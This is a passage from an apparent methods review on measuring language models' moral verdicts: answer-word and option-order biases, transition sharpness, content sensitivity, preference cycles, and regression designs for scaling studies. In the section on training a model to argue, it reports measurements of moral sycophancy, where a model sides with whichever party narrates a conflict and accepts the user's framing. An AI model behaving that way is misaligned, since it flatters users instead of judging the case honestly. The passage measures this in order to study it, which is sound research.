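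The text of each dilemma never changed, so Huang's *m* measures the effect of how the model has to answer. The same curve can also describe the effect of paraphrasing, but the study didn't test this.

### Three meanings of a near-zero bias

Three configurations had almost no average yes/no bias, for different reasons. The table gives their results for the pull towards a word.

| Configuration | Dilemmas near a tie | *m* (95% interval) | *s* |
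|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 17 of 18 | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 3 of 18 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.00) | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | 7 of 18 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.00) | 0.03 |

GPT-5.4-mini showed no bias despite many opportunities for one to appear, which Huang interprets as robustness. The study's supplement qualifies this interpretation because the interval still allows shifts that would count as substantial elsewhere in the data. The result also covers only words and positions. When the answer options were neutral labels such as A and B, the same configuration leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

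Gemini 3 Flash was so decided on most dilemmas that a bias could hardly appear. In the fit, its flat average comes from two opposing shifts, one towards the word "no" and one towards the option printed first. The word shift is small in stance units but larger than *s*. At an exact tie, it would make the model endorse the action about 23% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 77% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Claude Opus 5's answers were so sharp that the data could not settle the question.

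Correcting for sharpness made little difference to the overall ranking. Across the 23 configurations, *m* and the simple average bias had a rank correlation of 0.98 for both words and positions. The correction matters most for models that appear to have no bias.

Huang also reports that the bias profiles do not follow scale or release date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, both without reasoning, strongly favoured the word "no". The newer GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it had the largest bias towards the affirmative verdict, at 0.42. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had a larger word shift than the smaller Sonnet 5 (−0.23 against 0.05). These results count against a simple rule that larger models are less biased, but they cannot exclude a modest trend, because the panel has only ten models and their developers do not publish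 parameter counts.

### Why the transition width is not a temperature

Every request used a temperature of 1, yet the fitted widths ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. The width describes how strongly a model's log-odds of yes respond to its stance, whereas temperature acts afterwards, when the software draws an answer from those log-odds. For a direct yes/no answer, a temperature of *T* turns the log-odds (*θ* ± *m*)/*s* into (*θ* ± *m*)/(*sT*), so the observed width becomes *sT* and *m* stays the same.

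Huang checked the distinction on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, by comparing how often sampled answers were yes with the probabilities the models had assigned. This gave an effective temperature of 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron, close to the setting of 1. Their transition widths were much smaller, at 0.27 and 0.30, and turning reasoning on roughly halved them, to 0.15 and 0.13, without changing how answers were sampled. Temperature therefore cannot fully explain *s*, at least in these two models.

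Researchers can also use the formula to test the curve. In a temperature sweep on models that answer directly, the fitted *m* should stay constant while *s* rises in proportion to temperature. If *m* changes too, the curve does not describe that model well.

### Two ways to become sharper

Lowering the temperature multiplies the effects of stance and wording on the log-odds by the same factor. A model could also become sharper by giving its moral stance more weight while the effect of wording on the log-odds stays the same. If a model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5 doubles the weight on its stance, *s* falls to 0.25 and *m* falls to 0.1, so the effect of wording, *m*/*s*, stays at 0.4. Wording then reverses the favoured answer on fewer dilemmas, because a weaker stance is enough to outweigh it.

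A falling *m* can therefore mean that wording has less influence or that stance has more. Also reporting *m*/*s* helps separate the two. The table compares word shifts with and without reasoning in five of Huang's models.

| Model | Reasoning | *m* | *s* | *m*/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off → 8,000-token budget | −0.42 → −0.17 | 0.38 → 0.14 | −1.11 → −1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off → maximum | −0.11 → −0.13 | 0.20 → 0.14 | −0.56 → −0.93 |
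| Claude Opus 5 | off → maximum | −0.23 → −0.02 | 0.22 → 0.03 | −1.05 → −0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | none → high | 0.02 → −0.06 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.09 → −0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | none → high | −0.01 → −0.01 | 0.23 → 0.27 | −0.06 → −0.05 |

Haiku's results fit a stance with more weight, since *m* and *s* fell together and their ratio hardly changed. Sonnet 4.6's results look more like the effect of a lower temperature, although the margins of error are wide. Reasoning narrowed the transition in all three Claude models but in neither GPT model, so researchers who mix reasoning and non-reasoning models in a study cannot assume that reasoning sharpens every model's answers.

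### When the fit cannot identify the shift

Fitting the curve assumes that one transition width applies to every dilemma, that the two wordings shift the model by equal amounts in opposite directions, that a rated stance of zero corresponds to even odds of yes, and that the ratings measure the same stance that drives the yes/no answers. For paraphrases, using a single *m* also assumes that wording A always pushes towards yes. If the direction varies between dilemmas, the researcher should let each dilemma have its own shift and report the typical size.

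Comparing *m* between models is harder still, because each model uses the rating scale differently. The standard deviation of Nemotron's stance across dilemmas was 0.17, compared with 0.37 to 0.62 for the commercial models. A shift of 0.1 would therefore move a dilemma past far more of the others in Nemotron's ratings than in a commercial model's. Dividing *m* by each model's standard deviation makes the comparison fairer.

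Even if the assumptions hold, some data contain almost no information about *m*:

- If a model is sharp and every dilemma is far from a tie, both wordings get nearly the same answer whatever the shift. At a stance of 0.5 with *s* = 0.05, a shift of 0.2 lowers the probability of yes only to 99.75% under the less favourable wording, so a researcher would see about one "no" in 400 answers.
- If a model is extremely sharp, each dilemma either flips or doesn't. The data then show only that *m* lies between the largest stance that flipped and the smallest that did not.
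- If a model answers almost without regard to stance, only *m*/*s* can be estimated. Many pairs of large values fit equally well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" so consistently that its word shift was −0.88, with an interval from −2.18 to −0.66 on a scale that ends at −1. Huang treats only the direction of that shift as reliable. The same configuration had a transition width of 0.39 in the word fit and 0.95 in the position fit. The 0.95 is probably inflated, because averaging "no" to approval and "no" to opposition makes a model that strongly favors one word look undecided.

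Huang flagged 11 of the 23 word fits as unreliable, ten of them because too many answers were near certainty. All ten came from configurations with reasoning turned on. A scaling study could have the same problem if its largest models also give the sharpest answers.

The fitted values can also change with the form of the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", GPT-5.6-Luna's word shift went from −0.01 to −0.27, while the pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Huang detected no change in *m* or *s* in Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. The measured shift therefore depends on the particular change of wording as well as the model.

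Huang also used Haiku's fitted curve to predict the model's bias on ten new dilemmas. The average predictions were close to the observed averages (−0.44 predicted and −0.49 observed for words, −0.37 predicted and −0.32 observed for positions). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for positions the old average did better than the curve.

### Flips and close decisions

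Evidence from ordinary multiple-choice tests supports the idea that flips depend on near-ties. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 checkpoints of open models on 12 benchmarks, none of them about moral dilemmas. The researchers rotated the answer options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted a flip when the model's chosen option changed. They always took the most probable answer, so sampling noise could not cause flips.

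More accurate models flipped their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95. In a typical test, 85% of comparisons between a question whose answer flipped and one whose answer did not showed a smaller gap between the two most probable options for the flipped question. This fell to 70% when the stable questions were ones the model always got wrong in the same way, so the gap doesn't only reflect whether the model knew the answer. Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty causes the flips.

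The same association is weaker for moral verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 between a model's uncertainty about a conflict and its verdict flips when the text was edited. A flip rate therefore partly measures uncertainty. Greater certainty on a factual test may come from knowing more, but on a dilemma it may only mean that the model has become more opinionated.

### What makes answers sharper

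Post-training can sharpen a model's answers by amplifying small differences in reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result for training that maximises a reward while penalising departures from the original model. With two possible answers, the best policy adds *β* times the difference in reward to the original log-odds, where a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. If the model starts evenly split and one answer earns 0.1 more reward, that answer's probability rises to 73% at *β* = 10 and to 99% at *β* = 50.

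Whether this changes *s* depends on the rewards. Training makes the curve steeper if the difference in reward grows with the model's stance, but moves the tie if the same side always earns the higher reward. Dierking and colleagues showed something close to the second case when they fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including those on topics left out of training. A model trained this way could flip less often only because few dilemmas remain near its tie.

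Direct measurements of post-trained models point in the same direction but come from other tasks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. The models became more confident without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an "ethical entropy" of 0.70 in base models and 0.12 in instruction-tuned ones across four model families. That score comes from simulated interactions rather than from the probabilities of moral verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence about *s*.

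De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide the closest evidence on moral verdicts. Their training halved how often reordering the options flipped the small Gemma model's verdicts, and it cut hedged advice on a separate test from 25.5% of responses to 6.2%. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Without any training, putting four worked examples in the prompt lowered order flips further, to 2.1%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Fewer order flips therefore did not mean that framing in general influenced the model less. The effect of training on order flips also depended on the task. When the model judged which of two arguments was better, training raised flips from about 30% of pairs to 38.5%.

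Evidence that size itself sharpens moral answers is weaker. The same study compared Gemma models of 4 and 31 billion parameters as judges of pairs of arguments, and grouped the pairs by how strongly people preferred one over the other.

| Human preference | Small model flips | Large model flips |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Strongest | 22.7% | 2.6% |

The large model's flips are more concentrated in close comparisons, as we would expect if its transition were narrower. But if sharpening were the only change, the large model should flip more often very near a tie, and it flipped less there too. Either the order of the arguments affected its answers less, or the comparisons that divided people were not close for the model. We can't tell which from these figures without a separate measure of each model's own preferences. The models were also judging the quality of arguments rather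 than resolving dilemmas.

Among commercial models, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) measured the probability each model gave to its own favoured answer on a seven-point moral scale. This probability ranged from about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 were both among the sharpest. Huang's fits also show no consistent order by size. Without reasoning, the word-fit widths (smaller is sharper) were 0.38 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.39 for Sonnet 4.5, while Opus 5 was less sharp than the smaller Sonnet 5 (0.22 against 0.13). GPT-5.5 was sharper than GPT-5.4-mini (0.22 against 0.30), but the margins of error overlap.

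Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how certain they are. On business, economics and medical questions, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain in about 90% of cases, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were certain in only 20% to 30%. Together, these comparisons make post-training a better-supported cause of sharp answers than size. Sharpness could still rise with size in a published sample if developers post-train their larger models more heavily.

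### Measuring shift and width in a scaling study

A scaling study should estimate each model's stance from ratings collected in separate sessions before examining flips. The full set of 24 rating questions may be unnecessary, because in Huang's data the choice of number scale explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between versions, while wording and scale direction explained most of it. A smaller study could use one number scale and keep the other variations, which leaves 12 questions per dilemma. Asking the same version repeatedly helps less, since repeat noise was typically about 10% of the variation.

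The dilemmas should include many near-ties for every model, which a shared list does not guarantee. On one of Huang's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of 0.99 while every other model leaned against the action. Researchers can start with a large pool, sort each model's dilemmas by distance from its own tie, and compare flip rates within bands such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3 and above 0.3. Averaging the bands with the same weights for every model removes the effect of some models having more near-ties than others. Matching alone does not remove differences in sharpness. As the first table in this section shows, a model can flip 48% or 12% of the time at the same stance and with the same shift, depending on how sharp its answers are.

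The next step is to ask each dilemma in both wordings, balance the answer words and their order, and fit *m* and *s* with margins of error from resampling the dilemmas. Adding dilemmas helps more than adding repeats. With 18 dilemmas, the interval around GPT-5.4-mini's shift was about 0.2 wide, and halving that width would take roughly 72 dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues' consistency and entropy scores are a simpler alternative and measure wording effects and indecision separately, but neither score accounts for the distance from a tie.

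The study should report *m*, *s*, *m*/*s* and the number of near-tie dilemmas alongside each flip rate. If flips become less frequent with model size while *m* stays level and *s* shrinks, the larger models give sharper answers, but wording shifts them as far as before. If *m* falls while *m*/*s* stays level, wording pushes the models as strongly as before, but their moral stance now outweighs it. If both *m* and *m*/*s* fall, the push from wording has become weaker. Where a model's answers are too close to certainty to identify *m*, the study should report the range of shifts that fits the data or add dilemmas nearer that model's tie, rather than treat *m* as zero in the trend.

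## Testing whether stable answers still follow moral content

A model can achieve a low flip rate by repeating the same verdict regardless of the dilemma's content. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) that a model producing generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant. A scaling study therefore also needs to measure content sensitivity, which is how often a model changes its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes.

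### Pairing rewordings with changed facts

Suppose the base case is a woman who breaks down her neighbour's door because she smells gas and hears a call for help. A researcher writes three edited versions. The first rewords the case. The second changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the door. The third changes a decisive fact, so that she breaks down the door to borrow a ladder. The verdict on her action should stay the same in the first two versions and reverse in the third. The second version is a control, because a model might change its verdict in response to any new fact, whatever its moral weight.

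The table compares two models that look identical in a paraphrase study with two that ignore the case.

| Model | Verdict changes after rewording | Verdict changes after a decisive fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 80% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |
| Always approves | 0% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |

A and B tie on a test that only rewords the cases, and the model that always approves scores best. B changes its verdict only 5 percentage points more often for a decisive fact than for a paraphrase. With 100 cases, that difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so B may not be responding to the facts at all. If A were the small model in a family and B the large one, a plot of rewording flip rates against size would be flat, even though the large model barely followed the content.

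Content sensitivity also needs a baseline, because the random model scores 50%. Subtracting each model's rewording rate gives 75 points for A, 5 for B and zero for the other two. A stricter score counts a pair only if the model gives the expected verdict on both versions, which a random model does 25% of the time.

Sharpness also affects this test, since a small shift in a model's stance can reverse a near-tie but not a firm verdict. Where answer probabilities are available, a researcher can compare how far each edit moves the log-odds of a yes answer. If rewording moves them by 0.4 and changing the decisive fact moves them by 4, the fact has ten times the effect. Halving the temperature doubles both numbers but leaves the ratio at ten. The ratio becomes unreliable when the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 to measure.

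### Checking the edits

If 5% of the rewordings accidentally change the moral content, a model that follows content perfectly will flip on some of them, and the test will wrongly count those flips as inconsistency. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to 1,000 short cases, and two experts who read a sample of 30 agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But a sample of 30 with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%, which is twice the flip rate of Models A and B. Measuring flip rates that low requires people to check several hundred edits, or all of them.

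Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without distracting material, and scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. For comparison, they paired each model's answers to unrelated cases, and those averaged 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell to about that level under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect failure.

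However, scoring higher than unrelated cases shows only that both lists concern roughly the same case. Two versions of the gas-leak story would also produce similar lists, even though their verdicts should differ. A more demanding test would compare pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. If a model's lists are as similar across those pairs as across paraphrases, either the lists don't reflect that fact or the measure doesn't detect it.

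When a decisive fact changes a model's answer, the model may be responding to a word rather than the fact it expresses. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem with the incomplete prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A part of the model that affects the completion might respond to the moral content, to evaluative judgments of any kind, or just to the word "morally". The study therefore adds 32 descriptive pairs as controls to its 73 moral ones. A behavioural study can use a similar control by putting the same striking words into versions of a scenario where they make no moral difference. If mentioning a call for help makes the model approve of an action even when the call comes from a television, the model is responding to the phrase.

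Famous dilemmas make poor test cases for the same reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Newly written cases reduce this problem.

### When people disagree about the fact

Whether a fact should change the verdict is sometimes a moral question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) edited 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous dilemmas in ways known to influence people. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The edits spell out the benefits of killing him, describe the hostages' screams, or make the hostages the reader's family.

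Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family edit raised the rate of that choice by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3. The survey shows that people respond to these facts, but not whether they should. Someone who thinks morality should be impartial would count the family effect as a bias, while someone who believes in special duties to relatives would count its absence as a failure.

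Sauter and Schirmer also report that parameter count correlates with this kind of sensitivity. But seven of their models have undisclosed sizes, and 11 of the other 15 have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the correlation depends heavily on four larger models.

A study can handle disagreement about which facts are decisive by giving each version of a case to different people, as Sauter and Schirmer did, so that nobody compares the two texts. A fact counts as decisive only if a large majority of those who read the case without it reach one verdict and a large majority of those who read the case with it reach the opposite verdict. The study should set the threshold for a large majority in advance, for example at 80%. Contested facts can stay in the study to describe each model, but a higher number on them doesn't mean a model is better.

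In some contested cases, researchers can test whether a model's answer changes in the right direction when the details change, without deciding which answer to the original case is right. For example, people disagree about killing a gang leader to save ten hostages, but anyone who approves of it for ten should still approve when the number rises to a hundred and nothing else changes.

### Preference cycles

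The best-known evidence that larger models have more orderly values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, but they didn't use rewordings or changed facts.

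They found that larger models were more decisive, meaning that the models chose the same outcome more reliably across repeats and orders. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. The plots order models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so "scale" here refers more directly to general capability than to parameter count.

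Mazeika and colleagues caution that, despite the first trend, it remains "unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or merely random arrangements". A model could be completely decisive about every pair and still have no consistent ranking, so they also examine cycles in its preferences.

Three outcomes make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns. Two of them are cycles, so a model that chooses at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. A model that always picks option A also gets 25%, because averaging over both orders turns its choices into even splits. The fall to below 1% therefore starts from at most 25%, and part of it may come from small models that could not do the task.

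Sharper probabilities can produce much of the rest. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of three evenly spaced outcomes. It picks the better of two neighbours with probability *p* and the top outcome over the bottom one with probability *r*. If each pair is sampled once, the chance of a cycle is

*p*²(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)²*r*

Lowering the temperature makes the choices more deterministic without changing the ranking. In the next table, each row after the first uses half the temperature of the row above. The last column is for a model whose favourite in each pair was set by a coin toss.

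| Better neighbour chosen | Top chosen over bottom | Cycles, one fixed ranking | Cycles, random favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 84% | 15% | 25% |
| 84% | 97% | 4.7% | 25% |
| 97% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 25% |

A cycle rate below 1% is therefore evidence against random arrangements, which would stay at 25% if the model only became more decisive. But it doesn't show that larger models have better-ordered preferences, because expressing the same ranking more decisively is enough to lower the rate from 15% to 0.2%. Comparing each model's cycle rate with the rate expected from a single ranking at the same level of decisiveness would help distinguish better ordering from greater decisiveness.

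Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply. They used some of each model's choices to estimate how much it values each outcome, then used those estimates to predict its other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. That accuracy depends on which outcome a model favours, so it is less sensitive to sharpness than sampled cycles are. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that a model that picks A in both orders is often indifferent between the options. GPT-4o did this when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when the alternative was $1,000.

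A later replication supports the claim about coherence more than the claim about scale. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven newer models. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

A single ranking can predict a model's choices well on average even when some of those choices form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on tasks that included choosing whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models and tasks, such inconsistencies were larger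 than one ranking with random noise would produce, even when the prompt and the order of options were held fixed.

Their statistical test assumes that the noise is the same for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes, which allows some of the patterns that the test counts as violations. Varying the noise doesn't allow the athlete example, because no ranking can put each of three people above the next in a circle.

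### Ladders of graded changes

A ranking that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with graded changes of fact. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used, making a seven-step ladder for each outcome. Human reviewers corrected some of the ladders, then GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. Most concern politics, money and well-being, so the study tests values in general more than moral dilemmas.

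Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair at temperature zero, with the order balanced. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should still prefer a better version of that outcome. The main coherence measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of the 3,000 ladder-statement combinations in which the model never chooses a higher step less often than the one below it.

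The table gives the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4. The last two columns show how often a separate test detected a trend across the steps.

| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Trend detected, off | Trend detected, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

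GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and reasoning affected scores more than size did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge with scale.

A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the measure is very strict. If the six upward steps succeeded independently, Mini's 74.3% would mean about 95% of steps went the right way, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% would mean about 91%. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, even though its choices fitted a steadily changing curve almost as well as any model's. The researchers calculated its choices from token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip counted against it.

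Ajayi and colleagues also have a strong reply, which is that GPT-5.4 picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.4% of the time when it compared them directly with reasoning on. It could evidently tell the steps apart, but its choices between a step and an outside statement did not always reflect the difference. They add that random noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas models with reasoning on averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on ladders about personal freedom. That comparison is weak because it rests on only four ladders for the first subject and three for the second.

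Despite its name, strict monotonicity also accepts a flat line, which is the weakness this section began with. A model that always picked option A would win half its comparisons at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average curve was notably flat and it had the lowest rate of detected trends, at 58%. Some flat lines are reasonable, since the best version of a small benefit may still lose to a cure for a disease. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised monotonicity but made trends harder to detect, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter lines. Flatter lines don't explain why Mini beat GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, because Mini also showed more trends.

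The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues included models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, many of them now old, while the smallest model on the ladders with a published size had 3 billion. Coherence could improve steeply among weak models and then level off. Neither study isolates the effect of size. OpenAI does not publish parameter counts for GPT-5.4, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the smaller versions more coherent than the models they learned from.

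### Training a model to argue

The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues is evidence that training does not always improve stable verdicts and attention to content together. They used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels to train the small Gemma 4 model to write arguments that it would itself judge better. For each dilemma and each of five ethical theories, the model wrote eight competing arguments and compared them in pairs, in both orders. If its preference flipped with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

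Training halved order flips, replaced most hedged advice with direct answers, and made the model's arguments use "must" and "should" more often. However, moral sycophancy on everyday conflicts hardly changed, going from 45.3% to 44.0%. This measure works like a test of content sensitivity. The model is given each side's account of a conflict in turn, and it fails if it sides with the narrator both times.

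Acceptance of the user's framing rose slightly when the small model scored its own replies. It also rose, by 4.3 points, when the 31-billion-parameter Gemma did the scoring. However, the larger model flagged 54.3% of the original model's replies, while the small model flagged 5.2%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The four worked examples lowered order flips further and cut sycophancy to 26.8%, but they also sharply increased the model's acceptance of the user's framing. With them in the prompt, the model declared 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5. The same intervention can improve one kind of stability and damage another, so a developer who tuned a model to resist reordering could report real progress on that test even if the model's judgment did not improve or got worse.

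The experiment did not reward consistent verdicts directly, so it cannot show what would happen if a developer did. The researchers ran each version of the training once, though two variants also reduced order flips without reducing sycophancy. The experiment also does not show how scale affects this trade-off, because they trained only the small model and used the large one as a judge. Measuring that effect would require applying the same training to models of several sizes and testing each, before and after training, on both rewordings and decisive changes of fact.

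## Fitting the trend and stating its uncertainty

After measuring each model's flip rate, a researcher can plot the rates against the logarithm of model size and fit a line. Estimating the slope's margin of error is harder, because a study with a million answers may include only a dozen models.

### Counting independent observations

The answers in a scaling study are grouped in several ways. Each model answers each wording repeatedly, each dilemma has several wordings, all the models answer the same dilemmas, and the models belong to families. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing a study samples or manipulates independently. When a study compares models, the experimental unit is the model. Treating a model's responses as independent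 is called pseudoreplication, and is like counting one volunteer who reads 40 sentences as 40 volunteers.

The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. If each dilemma supplies *k* answers, the variance of their overall average is

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be for independent answers. Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between dilemmas rather than within them. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses by Gemini models to 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement. The intraclass correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. In a rewording study with 100 dilemmas, ten pairs of wordings for each and a *ρ* of 0.3, the 1,000 pairs are worth 270 independent ones. Adding more wordings could never raise that figure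 above 333.

The slope would be uncertain even if every model were measured perfectly, because models of the same size differ. Suppose differences in data and post-training make their true flip rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Measuring a flip rate of 10% on 100 independent dilemmas adds a standard error of 3 points. The table shows the resulting standard error of the slope when each family has models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters and the true slope is the same in every family.

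| Families | Dilemmas | Standard error of slope, points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.41 |

Doubling the number of families helps more than multiplying the number of dilemmas by a hundred.

### A regression with dilemma and family effects

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, faced a similar problem with factual exam questions. They asked each question in its original language and in English, and wanted to know whether the gap in accuracy narrows as models grow. A study of framing also compares two presentations of the same content, so a researcher can adapt their regression to flips. For model *m* from family *f* and dilemma *i*, it becomes

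log-odds of a flip = *α* + *a*<sub>*f*</sub> + (*β* + *b*<sub>*f*</sub>)*x*<sub>*m*</sub> + *d*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*m*</sub>

where *α* is the overall baseline and *x*<sub>*m*</sub> is the logarithm of the model's size, measured from the average.

- *β* is the average slope, the quantity a scaling claim is about.
- *a*<sub>*f*</sub> lets a family flip more or less than others at every size, and *b*<sub>*f*</sub> lets it have its own slope.
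- *d*<sub>*i*</sub> allows for dilemmas on which most models flip. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives each dilemma its own baseline in this way.
- *u*<sub>*m*</sub> is the distance between a model and its family's line.

Romanou and colleagues' formula has no equivalent of *u*<sub>*m*</sub>. Without it, the regression treats how far a model falls from its family's line as question-level noise, so asking more questions can make the slope look more certain than the number of models justifies. Even so, they found no reliable evidence that the language gap narrows. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the interval for the change in the gap included zero.

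Leaving out the question effects also makes comparisons between models less precise. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. With an effect for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question effects reduced it to 0.0130, because the models were then compared question by question.

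With only a handful of families, the regression estimates very imprecisely how much slopes vary between families. Even if a researcher knew the slopes of five families exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of slopes across families in general would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With three families, it would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Lin suggests using at least 20 models to get stable estimates from multilevel regressions of this kind, and treats comparisons of fewer than five as essentially descriptive.

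The family terms in the regression can be random effects or fixed intercepts. Most software treats them as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution, and assumes that a family's baseline is unrelated to the size of its models. If the developers with the steadiest models also release the largest ones, *β* will include part of the difference between developers. Giving each family a fixed intercept prevents this, because *β* then depends only on comparisons within families. This method gives a slope of exactly zero for the two families that flip on 30% and 10% of cases at every size. However, a family with only one size no longer contributes to the slope.

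Neither version can adjust for a factor that changes with size within every family. If developers post-train their larger models more heavily, or distil their smaller models from the larger ones, the estimated effect of size will include any effect of those practices.

### Takemoto's 75 configurations

Takemoto ran one of the largest studies of model size and moral judgment, and fitted a regression with intercepts and slopes that vary by model family. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, which collected 40 million decisions online from people in 233 countries and territories. In each one, a self-driving car cannot avoid a fatal crash, and the respondent chooses who dies. Takemoto generated 10,000 scenarios that vary nine factors, such as the people's ages, their number and whether they are crossing legally. Models with reasoning turned on answered only the first 5,000 because they took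 longer.

For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change in that factor alone, for example from old to young, alters the probability that the model spares someone. This gives nine numbers per model, which Takemoto compared with the nine for people:

*D* = √Σ(model's effect − human effect)²

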